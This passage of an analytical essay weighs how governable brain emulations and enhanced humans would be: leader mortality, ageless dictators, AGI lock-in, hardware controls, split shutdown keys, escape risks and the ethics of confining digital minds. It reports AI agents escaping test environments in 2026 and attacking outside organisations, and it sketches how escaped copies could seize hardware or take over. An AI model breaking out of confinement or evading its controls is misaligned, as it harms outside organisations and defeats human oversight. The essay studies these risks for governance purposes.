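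Enhancing living adults, if it worked, would remove most of this delay. A general or a chief executive who had the treatment would already have staff, money and allies. They might need months or years to learn to use their new abilities, and doctors would have to treat people one at a time, so enhanced adults would still multiply more slowly than emulations. But rivals would have perhaps a few years to respond instead of twenty. Even a modest gain could matter if the patient was already exceptional. Someone three standard deviations above the mean who gained two more would reach a level found in about one person in 3.5 million. The argument from slow arrival therefore applies much more to embryo selection and editing than to enhancement in general.

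### What changes when a leader dies

The effect of a leader's departure is hard to measure because leaders often lose office when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with economic growth. They found 57 suitable deaths among leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, and compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after each one.

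Growth changes for many reasons, so they tested whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally does. In its simplest form, their measure is

J = average of [(growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)]

σ² is the usual variance of a country's growth from year to year, and T is the number of years on each side of the death. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. It was 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats. From these figures, Jones and Olken estimate that a leader who is one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or 2.1 points in an autocracy. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. As a check, Jones and Olken moved each death five or six years earlier in the data, and the effect disappeared, as expected.

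Growth sometimes changed sharply after a leader died. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. But across all 57 deaths, the average change was almost exactly zero, because some countries did better under the next leader and others did worse. Death limits how long one ruler's decisions last, whether that ruler is good or bad.

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that leaders matter to economic growth, but not that anyone can tell which leaders do. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, kept the length of each leader's time in office but shuffled the order in which a country's leaders served. Changes in growth matched the real order better than the shuffled ones, as they should if leaders matter, and the effect was larger in autocracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's effect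 separately. Of 650 leaders who had served at least three years, only about 45 had an effect they could distinguish from zero. Easterly and Pennings agree that the quality of leaders varies more in autocracies, but growth there is so erratic that individual autocrats were no more likely to stand out than democratic leaders.

Growth is only an indirect measure of what matters for governability, which is whether people can remove a bad government. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) studies this more directly by comparing successful assassinations of leaders with failed attempts, since whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Part of that difference may arise because autocrats who survive become more repressive.

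Natural deaths seem to change much less. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012 (*What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Good Authority). The regime survived for at least a year in 87% of cases and at least five years in 76%. About ten regimes fell within a year, and only about three of those countries became democracies. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor think regimes usually survive because a dying ruler leaves behind allies who chose to support him and want to keep their positions.

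They contrast these figures with other ways of losing office, such as coups, revolts and term limits, after which only 43% of regimes lasted another year. But a revolt that removes a ruler is often an attack on the whole regime, so it isn't surprising that fewer regimes survive one. Measuring how much a ruler's death weakens a regime would require a comparison with similar regimes whose rulers lived on. A regime can also survive while its policies change greatly. The Communist Party stayed in power after Mao died, but his successors reversed much of his economic policy.

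### Dictators who don't age

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks death has been one of the main obstacles to permanent totalitarian rule. Writing on Econlib (2005), he argues that such a regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last. But to keep up with richer countries, the regime has to let future leaders see how people live there, which can destroy their faith in the system. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists longer lives for authoritarian leaders as one such development. According to 80,000 Hours (2018), Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still rule Russia if he had stopped ageing.

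Anders Sandberg disagrees. He used data on past political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects the risk of losing power, then calculated how long dictators would rule if they didn't age. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he says the average dictator's rule would lengthen by only about four years, from roughly twelve. Few dictators die at home in bed, because the ambitious people around them usually remove them first. *Stable totalitarianism* also points out that war and resistance, as well as failed succession plans, have brought down totalitarian states.

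An average increase of four years could still hide a serious danger. Suppose that 95 out of 100 dictators would fall just as soon if they didn't age, while the other five would each rule for 80 more years. The average increase would be four years, but five countries would have the same dictator for most of another century. Some evidence suggests that the effect would be uneven in this way. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), a researcher on autocracy says that once personalist rulers, whose regimes depend on them as individuals, have been in office for 20 years, death becomes the main way they leave. Ageing therefore matters most for dictators whom nobody has managed to remove.

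Death may already be getting weaker as a limit on power. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed around 55. Nyrup attributes the rise mainly to better medicine and to dictators getting better at keeping power, and warns that the rise leads to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict.

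*No Country for Old Men*, which covers dictators in 116 countries, finds that economic growth falls as a dictator's expected time in power gets shorter. A ruler who never aged might expect to stay in power for centuries, which would give him more reason to invest in the country's future. He might be better for the economy than a dying ruler, but the public would have even less hope of replacing him.

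### Keeping a ruler on file

A regime with digital minds might not need successors at all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible for an institution to pursue the same aims for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The plan would work roughly like this:

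1. Store the aims in a mind. A written constitution can't anticipate every case, but officials could ask a stored mind about new ones. The mind could be an AI or an emulation of one of the founders. Keeping copies in many places protects it from accidents, and comparing them corrects errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being wrong at a particular point, the majority will be wrong there only about 0.03% of the time.
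2. Give the work to loyal AI systems, and test them thoroughly. When they are unsure what to do, start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it. To make the answer depend less on how someone explains the question, brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss it.
3. Stop anyone else from interfering. The institution would need to be militarily and economically dominant, and to watch other people closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

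Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about the second step, because an AGI's values might drift with experience, as human values do. A very cautious regime could avoid this by banning the kinds of thinking that might change the AGI's values, or even by halting technological progress. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but they don't claim that anyone is likely to build one.

An emulated dictator could use the same methods. A copy of him with the same beliefs could succeed him, which would eliminate Caplan's problem of succession. Assassins would have to destroy every copy, so Hobbes's point that the weakest can kill the strongest would no longer hold.

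Backups wouldn't protect a dictator from his own guards, though. Officers who seized the data centres could refuse to restart him, and Sandberg's account suggests that most dictators already fall to people close to them. To be safe from a coup, the dictator would also need loyal staff, such as the AI systems in *AGI and Lock-in* or copies of one devoted follower. Staffing a whole government with copies would be practical only once emulations were cheap.

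A ruler stored as an emulation would also go out of date. If officials restarted him after 200 years, he would depend on them to tell him what had happened since he was stored. Giving several copies of him different briefings would make him harder to manipulate, but he would still depend on whoever wrote them.

### Parties and families that outlive their leaders

Humans already have ways to make power outlast the person who holds it. Jones and Olken found that leaders' deaths had strong effects in autocracies without political parties, but found no effects in autocracies with them. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found that 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions. Families can keep influence even after a dictatorship ends. According to *Why We Elect Former Dictators and Their Children* (2026), former dictators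 or their children have won the top office in about a fifth of new democracies since the mid-1970s. An enhanced ruler who built a strong party could therefore expect much of the regime to survive the ruler's death.

But a party has to keep recruiting new people, who may want something different. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares a constitution enforced by AGI to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means and treating their answer as final. Today, judges who grew up two centuries later decide what it means, and they can change their minds. A government that consulted emulations of its founders could lose that flexibility.

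### Longer lives for enhanced people

Biological enhancement could also weaken the limit that death places on power. Forethought points out that ending biological ageing could keep the same people and values in power, much as digital immortality could. It adds that parents might one day choose their children's preferences, so even a new generation might bring little change. Enhancement and longer life may well arrive together, because most parents would like their children to be healthy as well as clever, and embryo screening already covers both. Much smarter biologists might also make faster progress against ageing.

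Even so, enhanced people who didn't age would still be easier to kill than emulations with backups. Of the 105 leaders in Jones and Olken's data who died in office, 65 died of natural causes, 28 were assassinated and 12 died in accidents. Medicine that prevented every natural death would not have saved the other 40. An emulated leader with a recent backup on another continent could have survived most such attacks and accidents, losing only the memories formed since the backup.

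A modest extension of life would matter less than an end to ageing. If an enhanced dictator took power at 50 and lived to 110 instead of 80, the country might wait 60 years for a natural death instead of 30. That would be terrible for the people living under the regime, but the regime would still need a successor eventually.

### Term limits for emulations

The law could limit how long emulations hold power, since aging and death would not. Nyrup argues that democratic leaders don't get older on average because democratic institutions replace them regularly. Sandberg suggests term limits for very long-lived humans too, perhaps with a rule that nobody may hold the same job for more than a century.

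A term limit for emulations would have to cover every copy of the same person, or a president could hand power to a copy on the last day. It would also have to limit subjective time, or a fast emulation could experience millennia in office during a single term. The limit wouldn't have to require deleting former presidents, which many people would regard as execution. They could live on as private citizens, provided they gave up control of the government's computers and didn't secretly run copies of themselves inside the government.

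A term limit's main weakness is that somebody has to enforce it. A dictator who controls the courts and the army can abolish a term limit by decree, but not old age. Legal limits would therefore restrain an emulation that still obeyed the law, but do little about one that had already taken over, unless engineers had previously built a deadline into its software or hardware that it couldn't remove.

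## Controls that work only on emulations

Engineers can build a time limit into an emulation because it exists only while a computer runs it. Somebody owns that computer, powers it and knows where it is. The owner can pause the emulation, slow it down, record every message it sends or refuse to start a second copy. No government may lawfully do most of these things to a free person, and some are impossible with a human body. An emulation on well-guarded hardware could therefore be easier to govern than an enhanced human, or than anyone alive today.

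### What the owner of the hardware can do

Pausing a fast emulation would remove much of its advantage over the police. If a court ordered the data centre to pause a suspect while detectives waited for a DNA result, the suspect couldn't hide evidence in the meantime. A mistaken pause would also do less harm than a mistaken arrest, because the emulation wouldn't experience the pause, although it might wake to find that it had lost its job. Slowing is gentler than pausing, and could let a defendant follow its trial at the same pace as the jury.

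Owners could also log all of an emulation's messages and bank transfers, and save its whole mind once an hour. Engineers may learn to copy a brain long before anyone can tell from its neurons what the person is planning, so early inspectors would probably learn more from the messages than from reading the saved minds. But they could run the copy saved on the evening before a crime and question it, and its memories would not have faded as a human witness's do.

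A government that controls the supply of chips could also limit how many emulations run and how fast. Engineers might build some rules into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses this for AI, as a way for countries to support rules against losing control of powerful systems. One suggestion is to make developers spend a minimum amount on supervision, by any method they choose, so that competition doesn't drive safety spending down. If a similar rule for emulations reserved 10% of hardware for supervision, an owner with enough hardware for 1,000 emulations would run 900 workers and 100 overseers.

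### Salamon's prison

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon compares the control a project could have over emulations to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The prison makes their behaviour predictable even though individual inmates are unpredictable. A project could test an emulated person, restart them from the beginning, test them again, and then put them into a carefully limited role in a larger system.

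Suppose a laboratory wants an emulated biologist to review dangerous experiments. She can only approve or reject each proposal and give a short reason. Every morning the laboratory restarts her from the same saved state, which it has tested thousands of times. A human reviewer might grow bored, make friends with the applicants or gradually work out how to abuse the post, but the emulation has only one day to do any of this before she is reset. She also can't learn from the previous day's mistakes, so the arrangement suits routine work better than research.

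Salamon calls the image dystopic and says that moral objections might prevent anyone from using it. Its use is also meant to be temporary. Salamon thinks emulation is an unstable stage, because emulated researchers could design artificial general intelligence faster than humans can, and a single clan of uploads might take over the world's hardware through trade or hacking. The hope is that this stage would be safer than going straight to AI. Emulations are much more like people than an unfamiliar AI, so designers could prepare more of the safety measures before the technology arrived.

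### If processor time is easy to steal

An owner can pause an emulation only while they control the computer it runs on. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the safety of emulation depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if the owners of processor time can enforce their property rights in it, but more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal.

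Stolen computers would be far more useful to an emulation than to a human criminal. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, observes that a billionaire who leads badly will probably build an unsuccessful organisation. An emulation could skip most of the hiring and managing, because with 1,000 times the resources it could make 1,000 times as many copies of itself, all working toward the same goal.

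Suppose there are ten emulations, and each copy can steal enough hardware to run one more copy every day. After ten days there would be 10,240. If they had to pay for their hardware at the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour each, the first ten would need $9.6 million a day to keep running. Enforceable property rights would therefore limit their numbers without anyone having to monitor their thoughts.

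If computers were easy to steal, it would also be dangerous to wait. Eckersley warned that groups of emulations with reason to fear each other might attack first, and that the fighting might escalate in unexpected ways. Suppose two groups have 1,000 computers each, and the first to attack can seize half of the other's. The attacker would then have 1,500 and the other group 500, so even a group that wanted peace might strike first. If neither group can steal the other's computers, this reason for attacking disappears.

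Eckersley and Sandberg think the case for openness depends on the same condition. Developing the technology openly would be safer if the computers that run emulations can be secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. This makes sense, because published methods would let many countries and universities run emulations, making it harder for one project to get far ahead. But publication would also help thieves, who can't do much with stolen processors unless they have an emulation to run. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expect that security is possible, so they favour open science and free software.

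That security might take a lot of work. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley agrees with researchers who think hardware must be rebuilt from the ground up to be truly secure. Computers contain many smaller components whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody has rigorously re-engineered them to withstand modern attacks. Eckersley wanted researchers to work out in advance what hardware the most important AI systems would use so they could secure it in time, and emulations would need the same preparation.

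### Why arriving earlier might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that the risk depends on the order in which the research happens. Broadly, they think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulates 100,000 possible futures, each with random guesses about how much detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, and progress in computing, brain scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives once all three fields have advanced far enough. Computing was the last to do so in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

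When computing is the last technology to be ready, a million dollars can run one emulation at most, and possibly only a thousandth of one. People also get plenty of warning, because researchers emulate smaller animals first. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers have already become cheap and plentiful. A million dollars then most often runs fewer than 1,000 emulations, but in the most extreme quarter of cases it runs several billion. Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take those extremes, and says the results largely reflect the guesses used to produce them.

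An early date isn't enough by itself. In Sandberg's model, abrupt arrivals tended to come earlier than gradual ones, because they happened when scanning or neuroscience caught up with computers that were already fast enough. The advice to hurry makes most sense if it means finishing the neuroscience before the hardware accumulates. That was already becoming difficult by late 2026, when the world had enough chips for an estimated 2,000 emulations but nobody had mapped more than a tiny piece of a human brain. If governments held back superhuman AI for decades but let chip production grow, the first emulation could arrive very abruptly.

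Early emulations would also be easier to find, because inspectors could look for their power supply. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation uses much more energy than a human brain, and in a few it uses more than the world's electricity production at the time of writing. This method would not work in some later scenarios, where an emulation needs very little power.

Eckersley and Sandberg make a weaker prediction that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. If thousands of scans were ready when the software first worked, emulation could begin with many different people. Sandberg's working paper suggests that if scanning came last, a few brains might become the templates for a large population of copies with the same loyalties and failures. The drawback of scanning first is that inspectors might face thousands of minds whose thoughts they couldn't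 interpret, even though they could run them.

### Break-ins and machine-checked proofs

Recent evidence on computer security favours attackers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations as early as December. The EU's AI Act may not cover such accidents, because it exempts research.

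These break-ins show that confinement can fail, which is bad news for anyone who hopes to confine emulations. Two of the world's richest AI companies failed to keep software inside a test, and it then broke into the outside organisations. But the incidents don't yet show that large amounts of computing power are easy to steal and keep. A stolen emulation would need to hold on to thousands of an organisation's processors for weeks without anyone noticing, which is harder than breaking in. The attackers were also AI systems with strong hacking skills. An emulated schoolteacher wouldn't have those skills, though a fast one would have time to learn them and might be able to use an AI system that had them.

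Defenders could respond with computer-checkable mathematical proofs that their software is secure. Such a proof rules out a whole class of errors, so defenders don't have to test for them one at a time. Human experts take a long time to write one for a large program. If AI makes these proofs easier to write, defenders could check far more of the software that runs a data centre.

Each proof covers only what it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size wouldn't cover larger inputs, dishonest staff or the old hardware components that worried Eckersley.

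Defenders also have to protect every part. Suppose a data centre depends on 200 components, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that none of them has a serious flaw is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If proofs cut the risk to 0.01% for every component, that chance rises to about 98%. If ten components can't be verified and keep their 1% risk, the chance is about 89%.

In 2026, then, computers did not clearly meet the condition that Eckersley and Sandberg set for safe emulation, though AI might eventually help defenders as much as it helps attackers. Computers need to meet that condition by the time the first emulation runs, and a world that delayed superhuman AI would have some years to rebuild its hardware.

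### Who holds the switch

Better security would protect the owner's control over emulations, whatever the owner used it for. A company that could pause, copy and restart its emulations might have a very obedient workforce, and the public would then have to govern the company.

A writer in the forum discussion *A world of competing human emulations* thinks the emulations' position would also get worse over time. People who wanted power over others could fill private servers with emulations and do anything to them undetected. Governments might try to prevent this, but the writer argues that democracies are stable partly because their people could overthrow the government. Emulations on a private server couldn't, so the law would gradually come to serve those who could influence it. Hart saw the same problem in slave-owning societies, but emulations would have even less chance of revolting than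 slaves did.

One remedy is to divide control of the switch among several people. Eckersley said of military drones that a shutdown code could require several keys out of a larger set, though people might steal the keys. Suppose any three of five officials could together edit or copy an emulation, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single official. If one president appointed all five, the chance could be much higher.

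Stopping an emulation should require keys from fewer officials than changing it. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences nearly six weeks in the hour it might take to reach three officials. If one official could pause it but three were needed to restart it, a single corrupt official could cause delays but couldn't take control. An owner probably wouldn't adopt this system voluntarily, so a government would have to impose it before the owner became powerful enough to refuse.

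### One copy that gets out

Even excellent controls could fail somewhere. If 1,000 data centres run emulations and each has a 0.1% chance of letting one escape in a given year, the chance of at least one escape that year is about 63%. According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley 2019), Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, raised the fear behind this objection at a 2019 workshop, asking whether a single bad actor, once uploaded, might become "a hegemonic god, of sorts".

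An escaped emulation can't do anything until it has a computer to run on. If it needs 20,000 advanced chips, very few places could run it, and their owners would probably notice. This protection wouldn't last. If the number of chips needed fell threefold every two years, an emulation would need only about 16 after 13 years. The danger from one escaped copy therefore still depends on whether it can take over someone else's computing power, though a hostile government could run it in its own data centres.

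Escaped emulations are also harder to recapture than enhanced humans, because police who find one copy can't be sure that it was the last.

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) suggests uploading a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, so that no single emulation could go rogue unopposed. This would help if the others had as much hardware as the rogue and didn't share its aims. It would help less against one that had escaped with a long head start.

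### When control becomes slavery

The remaining objection is that an emulation may be a person. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a world in which AI causes a series of disasters in the 2030s and governments ban more advanced systems. By 2080, a company called OpenMind is trying brain emulation instead. Its emulation, Emma, starts as an average of thousands of volunteers' brains, so she isn't a copy of any one person. But by the time OpenMind releases her, there is strong evidence that she is conscious.

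Emma goes through most of the controls that would make an emulation governable:

- OpenMind tricks her into thinking that she has escaped, and watches whether she tries to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again.
- It regularly erases her memory even when she behaves well, so that she can't develop a plan.
- It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive, and uses fear and anxiety to stop unwanted thoughts.
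- It gives her a strong aversion to copying herself and to reflecting on her own values.

The first stage of this goal training takes about 10 million subjective years, which pass in just under two calendar years. Tests on groups of her copies take another 10 billion subjective years. OpenMind then sells her widely, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Bradley and Saad argue that almost anyone would call this treatment grossly wrong if a human were the victim. They identify ten wrongs, including destruction, systematic deception, brainwashing and the infliction of suffering, and say that OpenMind would have to justify all ten. They don't claim that aligning such a mind ethically is impossible, but they conclude that developers should delay creating minds like Emma until they have solved these problems.

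A defender of control could reply that safety sometimes justifies restricting innocent people, as when governments quarantine a traveller who may carry a deadly disease. But quarantine is short, and the traveller keeps every other right. The same reasoning might justify testing an emulation for a few months, with its consent and under independent supervision, but not putting it through billions of years of staged betrayals.

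Consent is also difficult, because a volunteer might agree to everything before the scan and the emulation might change its mind on the first day. *Uploading Brain into Computer* asks whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped working on its project because it no longer saw the value. If it would be ethical to terminate an emulation for that reason, the emulation's consent meant very little.

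People might refuse to volunteer on those terms. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, notes the danger of having one's mind run on a system controlled by someone with other interests. It adds that this may worry people more if they believe the emulation would be them. A project that offered no rights might therefore attract mostly people who thought the emulation would be somebody else and cared less about what happened to it.

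Kinder treatment could make some controls unnecessary. *Futures with Digital Minds* includes arguments that well-aligned minds would willingly do what humans approve of, so nobody would need to confine them, and that happier minds might be more cooperative. This is plausible for an emulation of a decent person, but the controls exist because nobody can be certain who is decent.

### With rights and without them

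Giving emulations rights would change which controls are available, so an emulation with full rights and one with none are different cases for governability.

| Control | Emulation without rights | Emulation with full rights | Enhanced human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Whenever the owner likes | Probably only with a court's approval, like an arrest | Impossible; a prisoner goes on thinking |
| Slowing | Whenever the owner likes | Perhaps through a general speed limit | Unnecessary |
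| Logging messages | Everything | With a warrant | With a warrant |
| Secret tests on copies | As many as the owner can afford | None without consent | Impossible |
| Restoring an earlier state | Whenever the owner likes | Hardly ever, since it would destroy memories | Impossible |
| Limiting numbers | The owner deletes copies or doesn't start them | Licences for new copies, but no deletions | Few lawful means |

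Even the milder controls could be controversial. Gizmodo asks whether an emulation would have a right to live in real time, so it could interact properly with the rest of society. Slowing an emulation to a hundredth of human speed would violate such a right, but capping it at human speed would not.

An emulation without rights is very easy to govern as long as its owner controls it and the public can govern the owner. If it escapes, ordinary penalties do little to deter it, because it has no property for a court to seize and no legal job to lose, and surrender would only return it to its owner. An emulation with full rights has a home, savings and a reputation to protect, so it has reasons to obey the law even when nobody is watching. But it can still run fast, copy itself and avoid ageing, and the authorities lose most of the special controls that might have offset those advantages.

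Supporters of emulation have trouble arguing both that emulations deserve trust because they are people and that they are safe because someone can erase their memories. The second argument depends on treating emulations as property, which is hard to justify if they are people.

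## How enhanced humans could escape the same checks

Courts could try and imprison an enhanced person much as they do anyone else, provided somebody noticed the crime. Noticing it may be the hard part, because ordinary checks also rely on people being roughly equal in ability, and enhancement would remove that equality. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* explores what might follow. He works on enhancement and favours it overall, but he wrote the essay to look for reasons that might change his mind. He warns that he doesn't believe many of the points as stated, though some give him pause. The essay is mainly about whether enhanced people would build dangerous AI, but most of its arguments apply to anything else society might want to forbid.

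### People whom nobody else can follow

Benson-Tilsen uses the phrase "intrinsic regulatory escape" for the possibility that enhanced people would be hard to regulate simply because they were so unusual. Parents, teachers and police have long experience with people in the normal range. Enhanced people might fall outside it because of their intelligence, the method that produced it, or the kind of family that chose it. He suggests that society might then be worse at:

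- persuading them that something is dangerous, since existing arguments come from experience with ordinary people
- teaching them values, and offering them sympathy, friends and a satisfying place in the world
- understanding what they are doing, and noticing when they are lying, mistaken or overconfident
- carrying out punishments
- living up to their idea of a sane society, so that they don't feel an urgent need to overturn it

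A bank inspector might not understand a trading system that an enhanced employee designed, and so couldn't tell an honest improvement from a clever fraud. Asking the employee to explain it helps only if the employee is honest. The inspector could still refuse to approve anything that ordinary reviewers don't understand. That rule would work for banks, drug companies and anyone else who needs a licence, but not for someone who never asks permission. It would also keep some useful inventions off the market.

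Punishment is probably the check that enhanced humans would find hardest to escape. A locked cell holds a genius about as well as anyone else, unless the genius can persuade the guards to open it. Hart thought that no individual can dominate the rest for long because everyone has to sleep, and that includes enhanced people. Detection is a much weaker check, and it matters more than punishment because the certainty of being caught deters crime better than the severity of the sentence.

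Benson-Tilsen also raises the possibility that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser, since researchers can increase only what they can measure, and IQ is easy to measure. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. He replies in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so better thinkers should be better at them. That seems right for someone who wants to act well and has trouble working out how, but it is less reassuring about someone who knows a plan will hurt people and doesn't mind.

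### When loopholes appear faster than officials close them

Even a modest gain in ability could make a large difference if regulators and the people they regulate are closely matched. Benson-Tilsen expects a soft threshold beyond which the regulators lose control, and he compares the struggle to those over tax evasion and media piracy.

Suppose tax advisers find 40 new loopholes a year and officials can close 50, so each loophole closes soon after it appears. If enhancement makes the advisers just 50% more productive, they find 60 a year while the officials still close 50. Ten more loopholes then stay open every year, and after a decade there are 100. If the officials had improved by 50% too, they could close 75 a year and would still keep up.

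Enhancement might not make officials much more effective. Benson-Tilsen points out that passing a law takes a lot of explaining, negotiating and waiting for people to come to terms with a problem, and brilliant ideas don't speed this up much. Most voters and politicians would also have been born before enhancement. An inventor working alone faces fewer of these delays. Enhancement would therefore help most with activities that need good ideas and little else. These are also the hardest to detect, because they don't involve large buildings, big payrolls or unusual electricity bills.

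Conflict over enhancement could weaken regulators further. Countries might quarrel about who may use it and then fail to agree on treaties about other issues. People who missed out on enhancement might stop believing they have a say in the future and lose interest in defending the rules. Parliaments might spend years arguing about enhanced children and neglect other dangers.

This partly answers Benson-Tilsen's own argument for enhancement in part 1, which uses the "reversal test". Making everyone less intelligent would probably make the world more dangerous, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it should probably help. But the present level is special in that institutions have spent a long time adapting to it, so a fast change in either direction could do harm.

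If that is the problem, the obvious remedy is to go slowly. Parents today can buy a gain of at most perhaps seven IQ points, by choosing among ten embryos, if the sellers' predictions are accurate. A person who gained seven points would be well within the range that teachers and police already know. Society would notice the change mainly at the top. If the whole population gained seven points and IQ scores kept their usual spread, the proportion above 145 would rise from about one person in 740 to one in 180, and a country of ten million would have about 2,000 people above 160 instead of 300. Universities and police forces would have to get used to the larger numbers, but they already have experience with such people. Nobody has met a person seven standard deviations above the mean, and a programme that aimed straight for that level would give institutions no chance to adapt gradually.

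### Who the first enhanced people would be

The first users of a controversial technology differ from the general population. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first parents to enhance their children might tend to be overconfident, hostile to regulation, or inclined to enlist their children in a cause. Governments that ignore international pressure against enhancement might ignore other rules too, and a regime that forces people to undergo enhancement might also force them to do dangerous work.

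A ban could make this selection stronger. Suppose 10% of parents are habitual rule-breakers. If enhancement is legal and 50% of rule-breakers and 40% of other parents use it, rule-breakers make up about 12% of users. If it is illegal and only 5% of rule-breakers and 0.1% of other parents still use it, rule-breakers make up about 85% of users. The ban isn't self-defeating, because it still cuts the number of rule-breaking parents who use enhancement by nine-tenths. But habitual rule-breakers would raise most of the few children who were still enhanced.

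Children often disagree with their parents, and many enhanced children would turn out law-abiding. How society treats them might matter as much as how their parents treat them. Benson-Tilsen worries that persecution could make enhanced people antisocial or reckless, and that even without persecution, being the cleverest people around might convince them that they know when it is all right to break the rules.

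He also worries that a large early cohort might form a close community. Its members could all make the same mistake and be slow to point out each other's faults. Outsiders might trust them too much, and the group might be very good at persuading the public.

In *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, Kornienko (2025) thinks that enhanced people are unlikely to unite into a threatening force. Some parents would choose musical talent and others strength or kindness, so the children would have little in common beyond good health. Kornienko also observes that people with extraordinary abilities, such as mathematicians and professional basketball players, already have plenty of chances to meet but haven't started supremacist movements, whose supporters more often have little money, education or status.

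The argument about variety is good, though it is weaker for a project that selects every child for intelligence, as the human-first route would. The argument about mathematicians is less convincing. Karl Pearson, one of the founders of mathematical statistics, was a leading eugenicist who believed that superior races should displace inferior ones. He and other distinguished scientists gave eugenics much of its respectability. Exceptional people can accept supremacist theories that are flattering to them, and enhanced people would have grown up hearing that they really were superior.

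### What is known about intelligence and crime

Criminologists have usually found that offenders are somewhat less intelligent than other people. In *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, Oleson and Chappell (2012) put offenders' average IQ about eight points, or roughly half a standard deviation, below the population average. In Norwegian population registers, which cover people at every level of ability, crime also falls steeply as ability rises.

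If crime rates kept falling as intelligence rose past the current human range, enhanced people would be unusually law-abiding. One reason to expect this is that able people can usually earn more legally and have more to lose from a conviction, so they have less incentive to commit crimes. This would be enough to make crime fall with intelligence even if intelligence had no effect on anyone's morals.

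But police records contain only people the police caught. If 100 people break the law in each of two groups of 1,000, and the police catch 30% of the offenders in the less able group and 10% in the more able group, the records will show 30 offenders in the first and 10 in the second. The more able group will appear to offend a third as often, although the same number of people in each group broke the law.

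The criminologist James Oleson tried to avoid this problem by asking people directly. *Criminal Genius* (Oleson, 2016) describes his questionnaire about 72 offences, ranging from abusing privileges at work to homicide. In 1997 he mailed it to members of a society for people in the top 0.1% by IQ, students at elite universities, and prisoners in the United States and Britain. The 465 people in this group all had IQs of at least 130 and averaged 148.7. In 2004 he gathered answers from a comparison group of 756 people whose IQs averaged 115.4.

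The high-IQ group admitted to more offences per person, and its members were more likely to have committed 50 of the 72 offences (Saxton 2018, reviewing *Criminal Genius*). The proportion who had ever committed a white-collar crime rose by about three percentage points for every ten points of IQ. That category includes tax fraud, forgery and hacking, but also some very minor offences, such as copying copyrighted material.

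The evidence also suggests that highly intelligent offenders are more likely to escape punishment. Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes* reports that the high-IQ group had significantly fewer convictions for each offence they admitted, and that many of those Oleson interviewed claimed to have escaped punishment for violent crimes. Marvelli (2017) writes in another review of *Criminal Genius* that high-IQ offenders were less likely to be arrested, prosecuted, tried or sentenced.

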